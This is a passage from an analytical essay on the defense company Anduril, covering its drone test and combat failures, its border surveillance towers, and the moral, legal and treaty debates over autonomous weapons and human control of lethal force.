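The company's next plant departs further from the manifesto. In October 2026 President Trump announced Arsenal-2, a shipyard in which Anduril is investing $3.7 billion. It will make parts for Virginia-class attack submarines, according to Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026). Nuclear submarines are among the most exquisite weapons. The project makes sense if exquisite systems remain necessary, but it is hard to reconcile with Brose's claim that new manufacturing methods come too late to help weapons that weren't designed for mass production.

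### Test failures and field failures

A cheap weapon has to hit its target fairly often to be cheap per hit. If one costs $200,000 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $1.33 million, roughly the price of a JASSM-ER. Such a low hit rate is a realistic worry. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril has acknowledged that Russian jamming limited many drones to hit rates of 10 to 15% early in the Ukraine war, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled.

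In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* listed Anduril's failures. The Journal took its title from Anduril's reply, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", which the company posted on November 25 after Reuters asked for comment. Anduril wrote that it runs thousands of tests a year to find faults, and that reporters had picked out a few. In one Altius test, a launch tube recoiled dangerously. Engineers fixed the software, and the drone flew two days later.

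Failed tests don't disqualify a company, and even Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter that concluded "The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet", agrees. General Atomics' rival to the Fury crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026).

Several of Anduril's failures were ordinary by this standard. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* mentions that a nail damaged a Fury engine during a ground run. A rocket motor exploded on its test stand in June 2026 without injuring anyone. In August 2025, an Anvil, a drone that rams other drones, crashed in a test and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Luckey replied that the fire covered 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest (2025). That would make the site larger than Switzerland, so he may have been counting airspace.

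In an internal 2025 memo, the Army warned of serious security weaknesses in another prototype, this one for its new battlefield network. Luckey answered that the login protections were missing from an early version that nobody meant to field, according to TBPN Digest's *Palmer Luckey goes on offense against Reuters over Anduril/Palantir 'insecure prototype' story* (2025). Anduril says it fixed the flaws within weeks, and the Army has since given the company a larger role in the network.

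The Navy's drone boats are a more serious case. More than a dozen boats running Lattice failed during an exercise off California in May 2025, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints a passage of the Journal's report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril said it fixed the fault before testing resumed. But the sailors also wrote that company representatives had misguided them, and Anduril can't answer that accusation by saying "we fail a lot."

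The Altius drone's failures are the hardest to explain as normal development. In November 2025 a military plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and it dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second spiraled down in a separate test. By then Anduril had called the drone battle-ready and sent hundreds to Ukraine. The company told Reuters that the crashes were isolated and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it didn't say how many flights had failed, and Reuters couldn't determine the number.

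In Ukraine, the failures happened in combat. The country's security service stopped using Altius in 2024, according to Journal reporting recounted by Loizos (2025) in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Schimpf conceded to Garfinkle that the drone hadn't matched Ukraine's needs and explained that Anduril had designed it for launch from aircraft, though the Altius that fell at Eglin had just been launched from one.

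Some evidence favors Anduril's Ghost drone. Britain's defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with a later batch, and Anduril says Ukraine still uses the drone. Anduril also kept engineers in Ukraine and redesigned Ghost as the Ghost X. A Ghost X crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025, and Anduril blamed a rotor problem that it has since fixed. The Army told Reuters that the model had performed strongly overall but needed better power management in extreme cold. Anduril claims that a brigade with Ghost X did "300 percent" better against its opponents than units without it. That suggests drones help, but it doesn't show that Ghost X is better than other drones.

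Anduril's defense of its failures depends on learning from each one. A former Atlanta worker told WIRED that engineers were under so much pressure to keep testing Altius that they sometimes began a new test before processing the data from the last one. If that was common, the company wasn't learning all it could from its failures.

Some problems at the Mississippi plant had little to do with testing new designs. An engineer burned his hand on an igniter in early 2025, after his team had skipped a safety analysis and worked without a shield. Later, emergency stop buttons failed when a machine leaked an inert chemical, though no one was injured. At the end of the year, workers still reported emergencies by phone or Slack, even though thick walls blocked mobile service in the main building. Anduril improved its safety measures after the burn. It declined to answer WIRED's detailed questions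 and called some of the claims inaccurate or misleading.

### The border towers

Anduril's longest-running product is its surveillance tower, which carries no weapon. Customs and Border Protection has deployed more than 350 standard towers, and in December 2025 it ordered more than 200 long-range ones for $363 million. Anduril is building more than 15 a month, a company spokesperson told Defense Daily (*CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*). Production is steady, but at up to about $1.8 million a tower, it is far from the cheap mass production described in the manifesto.

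Repeat orders for Anduril's border towers are weaker evidence of a satisfied customer than usual, because a 2025 law left the company as the only approved supplier, as an agency spokesperson confirmed to The Intercept (2025). Even if the agency were unhappy with the towers, it could not use the law's funding to buy from anyone else.

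## The argument that autonomous weapons are morally justified

When a border tower spots someone, a guard decides what to do, but some of the weapons Anduril wants to mass-produce could make the equivalent decision themselves. The company's leaders argue that this can be morally acceptable. Schimpf presented Anduril's policy case to the Senate's AI Insight Forum in December 2023. He asked Congress to bring AI into large-scale military use, to regulate how the armed forces use AI systems rather than how companies develop them, and to give users and industry a role in making the rules.

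Anduril's moral case rests on four claims: AI makes force more precise, autonomous weapons already exist, commanders stay accountable if rules govern the weapons' use, and rivals will build these weapons anyway. Someone could accept that ships have had automatic defenses for decades and still doubt that software can identify a fighter in a crowded street.

### Differences among Anduril's leaders

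Schimpf tends to present AI as an aid to human decisions. When Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI in December 2024, Soldier Systems Daily quoted him promising tools that would let operators "make faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". He presented AI the same way in *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, a January 2025 interview with a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril.

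Brose describes a larger role for the machine. He told The New York Times in May 2026 that Lattice has to distinguish a civilian airplane from a military one, track it and assign a weapon to shoot it, "if that's the intent of the human operator." He compared it to a military fire-control system, "because you are literally controlling acts of violence through software." He said the Fury launches without human control and fires weapons under human supervision. Supervision could mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person watches and can step in. Most of the moral disagreement is about the second arrangement.

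Luckey is the most willing to defend a machine that picks its own target. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, he asked where the moral high ground was in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. Stephens had seemed more cautious when he told an interviewer that an accountable person should be in the loop for lethal decisions. When TechCrunch asked about the difference, an Anduril spokesperson said Stephens meant that someone must be accountable, and that a human didn't always have to make the decision.

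Luckey's land-mine argument works against anyone who says a machine should never trigger a lethal attack, because mines already do that without any intelligence. A mine that could recognize a bus would be an improvement, but mines are a low standard. About 160 countries have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they can't tell a soldier from a child, so the comparison supports banning indiscriminate weapons as well as building smarter ones.

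### Shooting down drones

Anduril's moral case is easiest to accept for interceptors that attack other drones, because nobody is aboard the target and the defender may have only seconds to respond. Anduril's partnership with OpenAI focused on this kind of work. The companies planned to use AI models to combine urgent data and "reduce the burden on human operators", according to Defence Leaders' *Anduril Partners With OpenAI To Boost AI Capabilities Of US Military*.

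The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees objected anyway. One pointed out that Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air-defense system. Lattice can direct attack drones as well as interceptors, so commanders who get used to letting it act alone against drones may come to trust it to attack people too.

The Columbus Free Press article *Anduril's Lattice Is Now the Army's Drone-Killing Brain* criticizes Anduril's boast that Lattice works faster than human decision loops, which is good in a missile defense but worrying in a system for attacking people.

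Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Time-critical defenses would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule. Five seconds might stop an operator from approving attacks by reflex, but it isn't long enough to work out what is happening on an unfamiliar street.

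### Precision and identification

A guided weapon can hit exactly what its user aimed at and still kill the wrong people. On August 29, 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a car for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed ten civilians, including the driver, who was an aid worker, and seven children. The missile hit the car it was aimed at, so better aim would not have saved anyone. People made the mistake, which supports Anduril's case slightly, since software might have flagged the doubtful evidence.

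Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar error of his own. He was leading Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he objects to using them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing or planting a bomb.

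Arithmetic supports his distinction. Suppose a drone searches an area that contains 20 enemy missile launchers and 2,000 civilian trucks. Its software recognizes 95% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. If the drone attacks everything it identifies as a launcher, it hits 19 launchers and 20 civilian trucks. With 100 trucks in the area instead of 2,000, the same software hits 19 launchers and one truck. An accuracy figure from a test range therefore means little unless the tester also reports what else was on the range.

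Greater precision per attack also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If a new weapon kills half as many civilians per strike, but an air force strikes three times as often because the weapon is cheap and risks no pilots, civilian deaths rise by 50%. Schimpf's first request is to field AI at scale, so more frequent strikes are a realistic worry. Deaths could instead fall if small drones replaced heavy bombing. Nobody has good evidence yet about which effect would be larger.

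### Older autonomous weapons

Anduril's leaders are right that autonomous weapons aren't new. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a further order. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, can circle until it finds a radar and then dive into it.

These weapons do narrower jobs than the ones Anduril proposes. Phalanx fires in short bursts at objects speeding toward a ship, usually far from civilians. A radar signal of the right type is a fairly reliable sign of a military target, but there is no equally reliable sign that a truck belongs to an army.

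Even narrow systems have made fatal mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew trusted the classification and fired, killing both men on board. A Pentagon science panel later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. The case weakens both the argument from precedent and the idea that a person's approval is enough to make a system safe.

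CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Lattice, as Brose describes it, comes close to being such software. It also differs from a Phalanx gun, which protects one ship, because it can connect many sensors and weapons across a wide area. One wrong identification could therefore reach several weapons at once.

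### Who answers for a mistake

The Pentagon's answer is similar to Anduril's. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. Software can help establish the facts by recording what an operator saw and approved.

Recording who made a decision doesn't make that person responsible for everything that follows. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is guilty of a crime. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that this second rule fails for autonomous weapons, because a machine can't commit a crime and its commander may have had no reason to expect the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the opposite danger a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes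 the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Suing the manufacturer is also hard. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Victims' families sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law bars such suits over combat in wartime.

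Both sides can use that history. People made the decisions over the Persian Gulf and in Kabul, and the military punished nobody for either, so keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee accountability. But autonomy would make it even harder to find a person at fault. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no one was at fault. That would compensate victims, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think someone must be held responsible for a killing.

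### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose a commander approves drone attacks on mobile missile launchers inside a ten-kilometer square for the next 40 minutes. An operator watches the drone's video and can call off any attack. After ten minutes, enemy jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone.

| Decision | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target, area and time limit | Commander | Commander, before launch |
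| Whether this object is a launcher | Software, with the operator checking | Software |
| Whether civilians are too close | Operator | Software, if it can judge this at all |
| Whether to call off the attack | Operator | Software, following rules set before launch |

A drone that loses its radio link could fly home, keep searching without firing, or carry on with the attack. Its designers decide which of these it can do, and the commander may choose among them before launch. Luckey told CBS that Anduril's weapons all have a kill switch, but a switch that relies on radio would not work without that link.

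Anduril's position implies that the commander is responsible if the drone carries on, because the commander sent it knowing that jamming was likely. Human Rights Watch's argument implies that holding the commander responsible may not be enough. If a bus parks beside a launcher in the 35th minute, the commander never chose to endanger it, and nobody who could stop the attack is watching.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, area and duration, use only where civilians are absent, and human supervision with the ability to intervene. The drone in this example fails the supervision requirement once it loses its link. It would violate the ICRC's position more seriously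 if the commander had approved "enemy fighters" instead of launchers, because it would then be targeting people.

A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either, but the gunner aims it at a particular place, and it lands within a minute or two. The drone has half an hour left to find a target that the commander has never seen. Its flight would be close to the artillery case if it carried on for two minutes over open desert, but not for half an hour over a town.

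### American rules

US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. The main document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt from this review.

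The original 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons, which could attack only targets an operator had selected, from choosing new targets after losing contact. Whether this rule applies therefore depends on the weapon's category, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people often confuse the categories. If approving "launchers in this square" counts as selecting the targets, almost any drone could pass as semi-autonomous.

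Critics also object that the standard is vague. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says it is unclear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. Outsiders can't learn the answer from past cases either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

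Schimpf's second request, to regulate how weapons are used rather than how they are developed, would loosen this system if Congress took it literally, because the first review comes before development. His point is reasonable for software, since the same truck-recognition program can serve a border tower or a missile, and the danger depends on the use. But rules on use can't add safety features that engineers left out long before a commander received the weapon, such as the ability to abandon an attack or training data that includes ambulances.

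On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. Trump's memorandum also revoked some Biden administration restrictions and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, keeps accountability inside the military chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. Anduril published "Artificial Intelligence is Key to Advancing Our National Security" in October 2024, four days after President Biden signed his own memorandum, which pushed agencies to adopt AI faster but listed forbidden uses.

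Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved some in June, though NOTUS found that the bill doesn't specify what "human judgment" requires. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong protections in the annual defense bill. Time is short, because the Pentagon plans to choose the first commander of its Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

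Schimpf's third request was for industry to have a role in making the rules, which it already had when he asked. *Statements from the Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Schumer, lists Schimpf and the chief executives of Palantir and Booz Allen as speakers, along with critics from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center. Engineers know things about these weapons that legislators don't, but Anduril's influence needs less protection than it did in 2023. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* names Anduril as one of two firms whose share of defense revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors, and Luckey now helps lead Project Meridian.

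### Rivals and treaties

Anduril and OpenAI justified their partnership partly by citing the race with China. They warned that if America cedes ground, it may lose its technological edge to countries that don't share its commitment to freedom. Some American defense leaders have similarly said that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

This is a strong argument for research and for defenses against such weapons, but a weaker moral defense of any particular weapon, since a rival's willingness to use an indiscriminate weapon doesn't make it acceptable. The argument can also speed up an arms race, because Chinese planners can read Anduril's call for tens of thousands of autonomous aircraft and conclude that they need more of their own.

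Rivals sometimes agree to limit weapons. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. China had just put one on the market, but both China and the United States later joined the ban. Autonomy is harder to control, because an inspector can examine a laser, but a software update might turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. Blinding lasers also had limited military value, whereas autonomy lets a drone keep working when jamming cuts the link to its operator, as often happens in Ukraine.

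Talks at the United Nations have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to agree on binding rules by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped found, also wants a treaty. The United States opposes one, and in late 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons that more than 150 countries supported.

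China says it favors banning only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns and expands its abilities in ways people don't expect. A weapon would need all five to count as unacceptable, and hardly any military would want to build one. The clearest written commitment between China and the United States covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them.

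### AI companies that refuse

The accountability question became a commercial dispute in early 2026. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. In a June memorandum, Trump went further and told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use.

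Luckey took the Pentagon's side in a post on X, where he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argued that even a contract term against targeting innocent civilians would leave a company to decide who counts as a civilian, and that law and policy already have clear answers to that question.

Luckey is right that a contractor shouldn't control a military operation through its terms of service. But declining to sell something doesn't give a company that control, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's AI models weren't reliable enough to run them. That position is narrower than a moral objection. It is a company's judgment about its own product, which is the kind of advice Anduril wants officials to listen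 to. The law on who counts as a civilian may be as clear as Luckey says, but the Pentagon's rules on how much a human must decide are much less clear, so a supplier with doubts can't simply rely on them.
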